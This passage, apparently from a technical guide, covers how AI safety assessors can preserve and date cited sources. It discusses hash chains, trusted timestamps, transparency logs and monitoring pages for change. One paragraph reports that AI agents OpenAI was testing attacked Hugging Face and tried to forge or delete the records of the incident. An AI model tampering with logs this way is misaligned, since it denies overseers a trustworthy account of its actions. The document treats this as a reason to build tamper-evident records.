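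Their method uses a file called a fixity manifest for each archived page. The manifest contains the addresses of the original and the copy, the capture time, selected headers, the digests, and the exact commands that produced them, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The manifests averaged 1,157 bytes. The researchers used 1,000 pages from the Internet Archive to test two ways of distributing the manifests.

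In the atomic method, each manifest is a separate file. The researchers published each one on their own server, at an address that included the manifest's digest, and then asked four archives to save it. An auditor collects the saved manifests, computes the page's current digest and compares it with the digests recorded in them. This works even if the researchers' server no longer exists. A manifest doesn't count as independent if it is saved in the same archive as the page or in a partner archive, such as Archive-It, which the Internet Archive runs.

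In the block method, the researchers put 100 manifests into one file and saved it in two archives. Each block also contains the digest of the block before it, so a change to an old block would show. The manifests for the 1,000 pages fit in ten blocks, which took up 176,128 bytes, compared with about 1.16 million for the separate manifests. But to find one page, an auditor needs the whole series of blocks or an index to it.

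Checking a page took an average of 6.65 seconds with the atomic method and 1.49 seconds with the block method, making the block method 4.46 times as fast. For an assessment with 300 sources, checking would take about 33 minutes with the atomic method and 7.5 minutes with the block method. An assessor can ignore this difference, and may prefer separate manifests because an auditor can find each one using only the address of the archived page. The number of files matters more than the checking time because archives limit free use. In 2019, Perma.cc allowed ten free captures a month and had to raise the limit for the experiment.

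All 1,000 pages passed the check. This is consistent with the 88.45% in the later study, because the manifests covered only the original HTML and a few headers. They would not reveal a changed image or a changed score in a separate data file. A manifest also can't reveal changes made before it was created, so it is most useful when made immediately after the capture.

It is worth saving a source in several archives. WebCite was offline from October 2021 to June 2023 and no longer accepts new pages. An assessor who had used only WebCite and archive.today would now have a much weaker record than one who had also used the Internet Archive and Perma.cc.

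### Copyright and access

The assessor could avoid many of these problems by posting every capture online, but copyright often prevents this. A publisher normally owns the copyright in a report or article even if anyone can read it for free. Rules on copying without permission differ between countries. In the United States, courts deciding whether a use is fair consider its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount used, and the effect on the market for the work. Under these factors, a private copy kept to verify a quotation is easier to defend than a public copy of a whole article that the publisher sells to subscribers.

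Some sources permit republication. Mitchsavl's article, for example, has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone republish it with credit and under the same terms. The assessor should note the licence when capturing the page, since the publisher may later change the notice.

For sources without such a licence, the assessor can publish the cited passage, the digest of the full capture and a link to a public archive, and keep the capture itself for auditors who ask. Any reader can then check the passage's wording in the archive.

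Archives also restrict access. Perma.cc lets users make a capture private, and an auditor searching through Memento will not find it. The UK's legal deposit libraries collect British websites but are allowed to show most of them only on their own premises. Contracts can be stricter than copyright, as with the unredacted risk report METR reviewed for Anthropic. If an assessor keeps a restricted copy, the record should state who may read it and which office to ask for access, because the person who made the capture may have left before the audit.

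## Proving when a copy existed and that it was not altered later

An assessor who keeps the captures, digests and dates on one computer can change all three together, for example to hide a misreading after a developer disputes a claim. Even an honest assessor who stores them this way can't show that they didn't change them.

Sometimes the system under test can also rewrite the log. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, cites an investigation of an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The investigators documented attempts to forge, edit or delete the records of what had happened. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents should not depend only on records that the agents can change.

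The solution in both cases is to give a digest to someone else. The methods below differ in how much a single digest covers and how much an auditor must trust whoever holds it.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the digest of each log entry also depends on every entry before it:

ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ)

Here eⱼ is entry number j, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The starting value ℓ₀ is a string of zeros. The last digest in the chain is called the head.

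Suppose a log has 300 entries, one for each source, and the assessor edits entry 40. This changes ℓ₄₀, which is an input to ℓ₄₁, and so on up to ℓ₃₀₀. If the assessor recomputes only the digest of entry 40, an auditor who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch at entry 41. To hide the edit, the assessor has to recompute all 261 digests from ℓ₄₀ to ℓ₃₀₀, and the new head will differ from the old one.

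*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) gives a proof that two different logs can't have the same head unless someone has found a hash collision. The proof works for logs of equal length, but for logs of different lengths it misses the case where a digest partway along the longer chain is all zeros. Nobody knows how to produce such a digest, and recording the entry count with the head rules out the case anyway.

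The head, like the root of a set of linked records, protects against a deliberate forger only if someone else has a copy of it. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, describes a program that keeps a hash chain for AI-assisted work, and accepts that anyone who controls the storage could edit an entry and rebuild the whole chain. In Nakrani's tests, recording took about 39 microseconds per entry in a chain of 100,000 entries, so a forger could rebuild that chain in about four seconds.

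An assessor could therefore email the head to an outside reviewer every Friday. The reviewer could then detect any later change to entries made before that email. The email should also give the number of entries. If the assessor later deletes the newest entries, the shortened chain is still consistent, and only someone who knows the old head or length can tell that any are missing.

### Trusted timestamps

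A reviewer may lose the email, or may be a friend of the assessor. A time-stamping authority is an organisation that signs digests together with the current time, as a service to anyone who needs proof of a date. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the usual procedure, also known as RFC 3161:

1. The assessor computes the digest of a file and sends it to the authority with the name of the hash function and, preferably, a large random number. The file itself stays with the assessor.
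2. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the digest has the right length. It does not examine the digest in any other way.
3. The authority signs a token containing the digest, the time in UTC, a serial number and the assessor's random number.
4. The assessor checks the signature and the contents of the token. The random number shows that the reply is new and not a copy of an earlier one. The assessor then stores the token with the file.

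An auditor later recomputes the file's digest, compares it with the one in the token and checks the authority's signature. If both checks succeed, the file existed by the time in the token. A token can also include the accuracy of that time. If the time is 14:00:00 and the accuracy is one second, the authority created the token by 14:00:01.

The token does not show how long the file had already existed, so the assessor should request it soon after the capture. If an assessor had saved METR's results page in February 2026 and obtained a token on February 25, an auditor could be sure that the file with the old figure predated METR's correction of March 3. If the token were from March 10, the assessor could have made the file after the correction.

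An assessor can also show the earliest time a log entry could have been added. They add Monday's token to the hash chain, add Tuesday's entries after it, and get a new token for the head of the chain on Tuesday evening. Nobody could have known Monday's token in advance, so the assessor must have added Tuesday's entries between the times on the two tokens. The saved pages may still be older than their entries.

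One token for the head, or for a manifest of all the files, can cover 300 sources, but the auditor has to trust the authority that issues it. Adams and colleagues mention that an organisation may run its own authority for internal use. An assessor who did this could sign a token with any date they liked, so the token would not prove to an auditor when the copies existed.

If someone steals the authority's signing key, they can create backdated tokens, and according to Adams and colleagues nobody can then trust any token signed with that key. The authority may be able to tell real tokens from false ones if it has kept a list of every token it issued. An assessor has no control over that list, so a better precaution is to get a second token from another authority, because a thief would then need both keys.

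Tokens can also become invalid over time. When an authority retires a key that nobody has stolen, it has to revoke the key's certificate and should state the reason. Tokens signed before the revocation then remain valid, but without a stated reason, auditors have to treat all tokens signed with that key as invalid. Adams and colleagues also recommend timestamping old tokens again from time to time, because no key stays secure forever. Someone has to remember to do this if an audit may take place ten years later.

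### Merkle trees and transparency logs

If a timestamping authority backdates a token, outsiders have no easy way to find out. A transparency log makes backdating harder by publishing its list of entries, which anyone can copy and check.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe such a log for the certificates that identify secure websites. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It computes a digest of each entry, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single digest, the root, remains. For eight entries with digests D1 to D8, the left half of the tree is:

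- D12 = H(D1 ‖ D2) and D34 = H(D3 ‖ D4)
- D1234 = H(D12 ‖ D34)

The right half gives D5678 in the same way, and the root is H(D1234 ‖ D5678). (The full method puts a different byte in front of entries and pairs before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as an entry.)

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. To prove that entry 3 is there, the log sends D4, D12 and D5678. The auditor computes D3 from their own copy of the entry, then D34, D1234 and the root. If this root matches the one the log signed, entry 3 is in the tree.

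The auditor needs one digest for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many digests as the one below it. A proof for a log with n entries therefore needs at most log₂ n digests, rounded up. For a million entries, that is about 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. With a hash chain, an auditor who had only the head would need every entry after the one in question.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries. Suppose the auditor saved the root, D1234, when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight entries, it sends the auditor D5678. The auditor then computes H(D1234 ‖ D5678). If the result equals the new root, the first four entries have not changed. Proofs for other sizes use more digests, but never more than 21 for a log of a million entries.

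A dishonest log operator can get around both proofs by keeping two trees. The operator shows the assessor a tree with their entry, and shows everyone else a tree with a different entry in that place. Every proof is valid within its own tree. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave ways to avoid this to other work.

Readers can detect whether a log's operator has shown them conflicting histories by comparing the signed roots they received. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator signed conflicting histories. If the roots cover different numbers of entries, readers can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the operator can't produce if the histories conflict. An assessor can make this comparison easy by printing the signed root in the assessment.

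Certificate Transparency logs accept only website certificates, so an assessor can't record a system card's digest in one. Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could hold any kind of data.

### A dated forgery

None of these methods shows that the named publisher ever served the content. An assessor could forge a system card, timestamp it and enter its digest in a transparency log, and every signature and proof would still be valid.

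A timestamp limits when someone could have made a forgery. If the token predates the dispute, the assessor can't have invented the document in response. In many cases this rules out the most likely motive, but it doesn't rule out a forgery planned from the start.

Recording the encrypted connection to the publisher's website doesn't prove that the copy is unaltered. The browser and the server derive the same secret session keys from values they exchange. The server encrypts the page with these keys and adds an authentication tag, a short value that nobody can compute without a key. Because the browser has the same keys, whoever controls it could alter the recorded page and compute a valid tag for the altered version.

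The browser can rely on the tag because only the browser and the server have the keys, and the browser did not write the page. An auditor can't rule out that the assessor wrote it, because the assessor's computer has the same keys as the server and the assessor could have used them to encrypt an invented page and compute a valid tag for it. The server may have signed some of the values used to set up the connection, but it did not sign the page. A full recording with its keys therefore shows, at most, that the assessor connected to the publisher's server.

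### Evidence of who served a page

A publisher could prove a document's origin by signing it. The signature stays with the file, and anyone with the publisher's public key can check it years later. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes a standard for this called C2PA, which some cameras and image generators already use. They attach a signed description of who made the file, when and how, along with a digest that ties the description to that file.

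Balan and colleagues point out that cropping or resizing a photograph breaks the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but readers then have to trust that software. This is less of a problem for a system card, because an auditor wants any edit to break the signature. A developer that had signed the September 2024 edition of the o1 card could deny having issued it only by claiming that someone had stolen its key. The assessor should also timestamp the signature, to show that it was made before any revocation of the key.

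An assessor who can't get a publisher to sign a page can ask someone else to capture it at about the same time. If a colleague at another organisation, on a different network, saves the page within a few minutes and gets a separate timestamp, a forger would need the colleague's help. A web archive can also make this second capture if it fetches the page directly from the publisher rather than from the assessor's browser. The altered copies at archive.today are a reason to use more than one archive.

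The two people should compare the cited passage, since digests of whole pages often differ for harmless reasons. If the passages match, either the server sent that passage to both people or they colluded. If the passages differ, the publisher may have changed the page between the two visits or may send different readers different text. Comparing two people's copies is the most practical method for most assessments because it needs no special software or cooperation from the publisher.

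Some newer protocols bring a third party into the connection. In the design in *VET Your Agent* (2025), a client and a notary (here, an outside computer service) carry out the secure connection together:

1. The client contacts the website, and the notary takes part in the calculations for the connection. Neither can complete it alone.
2. Only the client can read the page.
3. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to everything the website and the client exchanged.
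4. The client can later show an auditor selected parts of the exchange, and the auditor checks them against the notary's signature.

Since the client never controls the connection alone, it can't invent a page and give it a valid tag. The auditor has to trust that the notary did not help the client cheat. The proof also covers only what the server sent to this client. If a script loads a leaderboard's scores from another address, the assessor needs a proof for that connection too.

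*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a zero-knowledge proof that certain data came from a secure session with a particular server. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. According to the paper, an attacker could not alter the data without invalidating its authentication tag. This holds for outsiders, but a client with the session keys can compute a new tag. The proof is therefore convincing against a dishonest assessor only if someone else saw the encrypted data arrive from the server or shared control of the keys.

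### Recent designs for AI audit evidence

Several recent designs, including AuditWeave and Brömme's proposal, apply these methods to records of AI systems or could do so. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes a format for signed records of an AI system's decisions. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published in June as RFC 9943, describes SCITT, a more general architecture for logs of signed statements.

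| Design | What it commits to | Whom an auditor must trust | Tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | A chain of entries for sources, searches, data processing, model outputs, decisions and human approvals | Whoever records the entries and controls the storage | The program detected all 2,000 random alterations |
| Blockchain anchoring (Brömme) | Digests of selected messages, approvals and actions of AI agents | The system that captures the events, and the blockchain | None |
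| AIREP | Signed records of a decision, the resulting instruction, the action and its effect | The signer and, at the highest level, an outside witness | All 54 release commands succeeded, and an outside program matched 17 of 18 expected results |
| SCITT | Signed statements, which can contain a digest in place of a document | The signer and at least one log | None in the standard |

None of the four publications describes use in a real audit. AuditWeave is available as free software, but its tests show only that the program computes its chain correctly. Nakrani made 500 each of edits, swaps, deletions and insertions, and says that a hash chain should reveal all of them by design. The program assumes that people record events honestly. It does not yet send the head of the chain to an outside timestamping service, which would close the main gap and is left for future work.

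Brömme proposes closing that gap with a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The system puts a digest on the blockchain, or the root of a Merkle tree if there are many events, and keeps the sensitive records elsewhere. An auditor can then show that a record existed by the time the blockchain accepted its digest. Delays and fees can cause digests to appear on the blockchain in a different order from the events, so the system has to number the events itself. Brömme also warns that a compromised system could hide a real message and submit the digest of a harmless substitute.

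A blockchain has an advantage over a time-stamping authority because it need not depend on one organisation's key. But Brömme accepts that timestamps or transparency logs could serve the same purpose under different trust assumptions. For an assessor with a few hundred files, timestamp tokens from two authorities are probably enough.

AIREP is more precise about what each record proves. A record that a monitor ordered an agent to stop does not show that the agent received the order, and a record that the agent received it does not show that the agent stopped. Abak defines three levels of assurance:

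- **Core:** the record has the right structure and matches its own digest. An attacker could still invent a whole chain that passes.
- **Authenticated:** the record also has a valid signature from a key that the auditor has accepted as the producer's.
- **Witnessed:** an independent witness has also signed the head of the chain, its length and the time, which reveals whether anyone has since removed entries that the witness covered.

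To count as independent, a witness must have a different key, and the auditor must have accepted it as a separate party, independent of the producer. The key alone is not enough because one person can own several. Even a witness that meets both conditions could be dishonest and sign two conflicting heads, just as a dishonest log can keep two trees.

Abak has also written a tool that takes results from LightEval, Hugging Face's software for testing language models, and records digests of the original files. The tool distinguishes tests that were not run from tests that the model passed. This would be useful in a safety assessment, though Abak describes AIREP as experimental. The test by an outsider, Joel Hillier, is encouraging but limited, because Hillier had received the expected answers with the test files. One result from Hillier's program differed from the expected answer, which the project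 attributes to an error in its own answer key.

SCITT has the most promising structure for assessments, although Birkholz and colleagues wrote it with software supply chains in mind. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a log. The log checks the signature and whether the statement meets its admission rules, then adds the statement and returns a receipt that includes an inclusion proof. An auditor can check the receipt without contacting the log, and the issuer can register the same statement with several logs.

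What the receipt proves depends on the issuer. If an assessor registers the statement "I downloaded a file with this digest from this address", the auditor learns only that the assessor said so. If the developer registers the digest of its own system card, the auditor has evidence of the card's origin and date. If the developer later registers a revision, the old statement stays in the log. The developer could decline to register an embarrassing document, so a missing entry doesn't show that the document never existed.

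Developers and assessors would also need compatible software to use such logs. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), the specification for that software, was still a draft in May 2026.

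## Detecting that a source has changed

A dated, intact copy of a source doesn't show whether the publisher has since rewritten the live page, so someone has to keep checking it. An assessor who notices a change early can correct the claim before a reader follows the link and finds different text, and can save the new version while it is online.

A monitor is a program that makes these checks on a schedule and picks out the changes that might affect a claim.

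### One monitoring cycle

Suppose that an assessor cites a company's policy for the sentence "We must test every model before release" (an invented example). The monitor then repeats six steps:

1. **Fetch the source again.** The monitor uses the same kind of client, location and language settings as the original capture, because a different setting could produce a different page.
2. **Confirm that the fetch worked.** A test for robots can arrive with a success code and look like a rewritten policy. If the monitor can't find the main content, it records the result as "unknown" and tries again later.
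3. **Compare digests.** If the new file has the same digest as the old one, the monitor logs the time and stops. If not, it extracts the text from both captures with the same version of the same program and compares the digests of the two texts.
4. **Produce a text difference.** This is a list of the words that the publisher added, removed or replaced.
5. **Decide whether the cited passage changed.** The monitor searches the new text for the exact sentence and for any paragraph that qualifies it. If both are still there, it stores the difference without alerting anyone.
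6. **Alert the owner of the claim.** The owner receives the old and new wording, both captures, and the times of the last fetch with the old text and the first with the new. What the change does to the claim is for a person to judge.

Checks that find no change are worth logging. If the checks on Monday and Tuesday found the old sentence and Wednesday's found the new one, the publisher made the change between Tuesday's and Wednesday's checks. Without the log entry for Tuesday, the assessor could say only that the change happened after Monday's check.

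### What ETag and Last-Modified can tell

Servers can send two headers that may make much of this work unnecessary. An ETag is a label for the current version of a representation, and Last-Modified gives the time of its last change. A monitor can include the old ETag in its next request. If the label is still current, the server replies with the code 304 ("Not Modified") and leaves out the content.

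*Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) distinguishes strong ETags from weak ones and defines a strong ETag as one that changes whenever the content a reader would receive changes. A strong ETag may also change for other reasons, such as a new content type, so a new ETag does not prove that the text is different.

A weak label, which starts with "W/", can stay the same when the content changes. The current standard, quoted in the mailing-list message *Re: ETags, If-Match and database versions*, lets servers use weak labels to decide whether a reader's stored copy is still good enough. A server that treats two versions as equivalent can therefore send a 304 (Not Modified) reply even though a word has changed.

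The Last-Modified header gives the time only to the second, and servers often get it wrong. Kavanagh's article on these headers lists several causes: machines that serve the same site may disagree about the time, a new release may restore old file dates, or the date may describe only one part of a page built from many. Some servers fill in the time of the current request, which makes the page look new on every visit.

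Both headers describe a single file, not anything its scripts load, and the publisher's own server sets them. A monitor can download a file when either header changes, but it should also download every file in full from time to time, even if the headers have not changed.

*Semantic Validators for HTTP* (Jurkovikj, 2026) proposes a new header, Semantic-ETag, that identifies the meaning of a resource instead of a particular representation of it. This could reduce false alarms when a representation changes but its meaning does not. But the server would define which versions mean the same, so an assessor who relied on the header would be trusting the publisher to decide which changes matter.

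### False alarms on the GPT-5 card page

A monitor that sends an alert whenever a page's digest changes will send far too many. ConductAtlas's records of the web page for OpenAI's GPT-5 system card are a good example.

ConductAtlas is a commercial tracker funded by subscriptions, and paying users get same-day alerts. According to its *How the archive is captured and verified*, the service downloads each document daily and computes its SHA-256 digest. If the digest has changed, the service compares the old and new text sentence by sentence. The summaries of changes are machine-written. ConductAtlas uses Anthropic's Claude models for its analysis and acknowledges that they make some classification errors.

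OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* page contains a short introduction to the model, followed by a "Keep reading" list of recent OpenAI articles. ConductAtlas extracts 13 or 14 "sentences" from the page. The full card is a separate document linked from the page, so monitoring the page would not detect a change to the card.

ConductAtlas recorded at least nine changes to this page in September 2026.

| Date of record | What changed |
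|---|---|
| September 2 | One link to a related article added, one removed |
| September 5 | One link added, one removed |
| September 7 | Two links added, two removed |
| September 9 | Two links added, two removed, and the page title dropped from the start of the extracted text |
| September 10 | Minor formatting, according to ConductAtlas |
| September 23, 24, 26 and 30 | One or two "sentences" on each date |

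An assessor might cite this page for OpenAI's statement that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking precautions anyway. That statement is identical in the versions from August 27 and September 2, 5, 7 and 9, but ConductAtlas's comparison for September 2 shows it as part of a modified sentence because the program joined the statement to the list of links that follows. If 200 cited pages changed as often as this one, the assessor would receive 1,800 alerts in a month.

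The summaries also contain mistakes. In its September 7 summary, ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI replaced one link with three others, but one of the three was already in the old text. In its September 9 summary, it reports three new articles, but one of them, "An Alien Mind", was already on the old list.

In a more misleading record from June 2026, ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI removed three sentences about feedback and testing from its safety page. Two are still in the new text, where the program had joined them to neighbouring words, and the third consisted of link labels and a video error message. The real difference was that the page title and three copies of that error message were gone. Someone who read only the summary could accuse OpenAI of deleting safety commitments that were still on the page.

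ConductAtlas found this kind of error in its own August 27 record of a change to the GPT-5 page. It withdrew the record on October 8, 2026, after a new extraction program, installed the day before, produced the same text from both captures. The program ignores page titles, navigation and lists of related articles. The September comparisons above show differences in just these features, so the program would probably remove most of them too.

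Digests of extracted text can also raise false alarms. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, a study of which sources AI search engines cite, Sielinski (2026) compared checksums of the readable text of cited pages over nine days to see whether the pages were changing. Most stayed the same, but pages from runnersworld.com differed at every comparison. Sielinski suspects that advertisements, timestamps or similar elements caused the differences, but did not test this.

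### Isolating the relevant text

Open Terms Archive avoids many of these false alarms by choosing which part of a page to track. It is a free, open-source program for following changes to companies' terms and policies, with public collections run by different groups. According to Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts*, the program saves a snapshot of each document several times a day and extracts the relevant text in three steps:

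1. It selects the part of the page that contains the terms.
2. It removes unrelated content inside that part, such as advertisements and internal links.
3. It filters out details that change constantly, such as tracking codes in links or dates written as "three days ago".

Open Terms Archive records a new version only if the text left after its rules remove unwanted parts of the page has changed. Its *Terms reference* gives the example of a user agreement in the same block of a page as a menu of other policies. A rule that selects the whole block also captures the menu, so a new menu item would look like a change to the agreement. A second rule removes the menu. A rule that removed the "Keep reading" list from the GPT-5 page would have prevented the alarms about links.

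Open Terms Archive has a generative AI collection, run from Bremen, Germany, that has tracked 56 documents from 12 services twice a day since November 11, 2025. These are terms and usage policies, not system cards, but an assessor can run the same program on their own list of sources. A PDF needs no rule for selecting which part to track, because the whole file is normally the document.

The rules depend on the layout of the page, and a redesign can break them. Open Terms Archive's *Declarations maintenance* describes three failures: the program may be unable to fetch the document, fetch the page but fail to extract the text, or extract too much and report irrelevant changes. Whoever runs the monitor can see these failures, but a rule can also fail without any sign, for example if the publisher adds an important exception in a box beside the main text and the rule still selects only the main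 text.

Open Terms Archive keeps the original snapshots, so its users can correct a bad rule and extract the text again. It also keeps each old rule with the date it stopped applying, because a rule written for today's layout may not work on a snapshot from last year.

Tracking changes to sources takes continuing work. An earlier generative AI collection, started for a research project and later taken over by volunteers, covered 141 documents from 48 services. Open Terms Archive lists the collection's end date as December 1, 2025. An assessor who expects an audit in five years should not rely on a public tracker alone.

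### Small changes with large effects

Some monitors try to reduce false alarms by ignoring small changes. They give the old and new text a similarity score and send an alert only if the score is below a threshold. One common score is Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of short word sequences in two texts:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A is the set of three-word sequences in the old text, and B is the set in the new text. The score is the number of sequences in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Identical texts score 1.

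Suppose a 1,000-word policy has 998 three-word sequences, all different, and the company changes one "must" in the middle to "may". Three sequences contain that word, so three old ones disappear and three new ones replace them. The two versions share 995 of 1,001 distinct sequences, so the monitor rates them as about 99.4% similar even though the company has removed a duty.

Suppose instead the company leaves the policy alone and the website adds 100 words of related links at the end. The texts share all 998 old sequences out of a total of 1,098, which gives a score of 0.909. This harmless change lowers the score much more than the important one did, so any threshold that flags the new "may" will also flag the links.

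With a threshold of 0.95, the company could change eight separate words without triggering an alert, because the score would still be 974/1,022, or 0.953. Changing a ninth word would bring the score below the threshold.

Comparing only the cited sentence works better. In a 25-word sentence, the same edit lowers the score to 20/26, or 0.77. But once the monitor has isolated the sentence, it can just check for an exact match. Similarity scores are more useful when the exact sentence has disappeared. The monitor can then compare the cited sentence with every paragraph of the new page and show the owner the closest match, which may be the same sentence reworded or moved. It can also highlight changed numbers and words such as "must", "may", "not" and "unless".

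### Changes between two checks

A monitor sees only what the server returns at the moment of each check. Suppose that it checks every T hours, and that a publisher makes a change and reverses it after d hours, where d is less than T. If the change is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, the probability that a check falls while it is live is

P = d / T

Open Terms Archive checks for changes twice a day. If the checks are evenly spaced, 12 hours apart, they would catch a change that lasts 3 hours with probability 3/12, or 0.25. A daily check would catch it with probability 0.125. To be certain of catching it, the monitor would have to check at least every 3 hours.

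Two organisations that each check a source every 12 hours are more likely to detect a change if they coordinate their schedules. If one checks six hours after the other, the source is checked every six hours and the probability of detection rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If their schedules are unrelated, the probability is 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44.

The formula assumes that the publisher does not time changes to avoid the checks. ConductAtlas publishes the approximate time of its main daily batch, so a company could plan around it. Most short-lived changes are probably accidents, such as a page published too early, but checking at a random time within each interval would prevent such planning without requiring more checks.

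A monitor will find a change that lasts, on average half a checking interval after it happens, but it may merge several changes into one. According to ConductAtlas' *The June Privacy Rewrite*, OpenAI revised its privacy policy four times between June 6 and June 12, 2026. A weekly check would have shown these revisions as one or two differences, so the assessor could not have said which words changed on which day.

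### What 89 days of registry changes showed

When there are many sources and little time, it seems sensible to re-check the ones that change most. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested this idea on the official registry of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI agents find and use outside tools. The registry lists MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools, and describes each in up to 100 characters. Security researchers have judged servers by such descriptions, so Bharti wanted to know how long the descriptions stay current.

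Bharti's software copied the registry every four hours and saved the copy if anything had changed. This gave 120 observations over 88.6 days, from April 30 to July 28, 2026, while the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. For each server, Bharti computed one digest of the whole entry and another of the description alone.

Most changes came from a small share of entries. Among the 18,748 servers that appeared in at least ten intervals between observations, 75% never changed, and the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions had changed at least once.

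An estimate based on the daily rate would have been much too high. On a typical day 1.465% of entries changed, which suggests that

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%

would change within 30 days. This is three times the measured figure, because the calculation treats every change as if it affected a new entry, when many were repeated changes to the same busy ones.

Bharti then ranked the servers by how often their descriptions had changed in the first 44 days, and calculated that re-checking only the top 5% would catch 19.3% of the listed servers whose descriptions changed later. With 60 days of history, it would catch 21.5%.

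Past changes helped predict future ones. Among servers present throughout, 13.8% of those whose descriptions changed in the first half of the study changed them again in the second, compared with 2.8% of the others. But after 44 days only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their descriptions, and a 5% budget covers 609. The ranking has no basis for ordering the rest. About half of the later description changes came from servers that had not yet joined the registry when Bharti made the ranking. When those servers are included, the top 5% covers only about 9% to 12% of the servers whose descriptions changed.

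Bharti therefore recommends re-checking a judgement whenever the digest of its text changes, and re-checking the whole registry at fixed intervals. Re-checking N entries every C days takes N/C checks a day, or about 2,700 for a weekly round of this registry. Digest changes added about 39 descriptions a day in the last 30 days of the study. The first version of the paper gave this figure as about 20.

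Bharti also examined a commercial scanner he runs, which uses a language model to judge descriptions and stores a digest of the text it judged. A comparison with the live registry initially suggested that 781 of 18,543 judgements rested on outdated text, but 34 of these were the false alarms over spaces mentioned earlier.

Of the 747 real cases, 379 were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. Only 13 of the 747 had passed the expiry date the scanner gave each judgement, so a check based on those dates would have missed nearly all of them. Bharti has not released the scanner's data, so nobody else can check these counts.

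The percentages may not apply to AI safety assessments, which cite much longer documents from far fewer publishers. The problem with ranking probably does apply, because someone starting a new assessment has no record of how often most of its sources change.

### How often to re-check

For an assessment with 300 sources, a program can check every source daily. This takes eight minutes at the median of 1.6 seconds that Zhang measured for a simple download. The program needs the slower browser only for pages that require it. The assessor will learn of any lasting change within about a day if the fetch works, and can have the program check the sources for a few central claims more often. To have probability p of catching a change that lasts d hours, the program must check at least every d/p hours. For example, checking every 6 hours gives an even chance of catching a change that lasts 3 hours.

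Some sources need a person, for example because the site blocks programs or requires a login. Here each check has a real cost, and the assessor has to balance it against the harm of not noticing a change. Let c be the minutes a check takes, λ the expected number of changes to the cited passage per day, and h the minutes the assessor would spend to avoid one day of an outdated claim. A check every T days costs c/T minutes a day. A change goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, which adds λhT/2. The total is lowest when

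T = √(2c / λh)

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes, the passage changes about once in 300 days, and avoiding one day of being out of date is worth 10 minutes of work. Then the best interval between checks, T, is √180, or about 13 days. If the passage changed four times as often, the best interval would be half as long, about a week. The formula works only if the passage changes much less often than the assessor checks it, and the assessor usually has to guess the rate of change, λ.

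A source's age can help with that guess. Bharti found that descriptions changed roughly five to ten times as often in a server's first week as in its tenth. Similarly, OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card one day after its publication date, and METR corrected its figure for Opus 4.6 eleven days after adding it. New sources therefore need more frequent checks, even though they have no history of change.

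| Source | How often to check |
|---|---|
| Live page behind a central claim | Every 6 hours |
| Any other source that a program can fetch | Daily |
| Source that needs a person, in its first ten weeks | Weekly |
| Older source that needs a person | Every two weeks |
| Numbered version that needs a person | Monthly, mainly to see whether the host has removed it |

The last three intervals are starting points based on the invented costs above. Whatever the schedule, the assessor should check every source on the day the assessment comes out.

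Checking a page more often will not detect a change that a company publishes at a different address. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with the law. A monitor on the older policy's page could have shown no change, even though the company's legal commitments were now in another document. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, whose Watchtower site tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and explains what they mean. An assessor can consult such a site and also monitor the page where a company lists its policies, since a new title there would show up as a change.

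## What laws, standards and published assessments require or record

Assessors who save copies of cited web pages usually do so by choice. The laws below require AI developers to keep their own records, such as test results and safety plans, but not the papers and web pages those records cite. Financial auditors work under stricter rules, which sometimes require them to keep a copy. Researchers who grade AI companies tend to publish quotations and links, so readers may be unable to check their reasoning in a few years if the linked pages have changed or disappeared.

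### Retention rules

| Text | What someone has to keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), Article 18 | The technical documentation of a high-risk system, the provider's quality-management documents and decisions by outside certifiers | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act (2024), Article 19 | The logs that a high-risk system generates automatically | At least six months |
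| California's SB 53 (2025) | Information that a developer has redacted from a published safety document | 5 years |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | An unredacted safety protocol with the dates of its revisions, and details of tests | As long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation | The financial auditor's file | Ordinarily at least 5 years from the auditor's report |
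| AS 1215, the US standard for audits of public companies | The financial auditor's file | 7 years from the release of the report |

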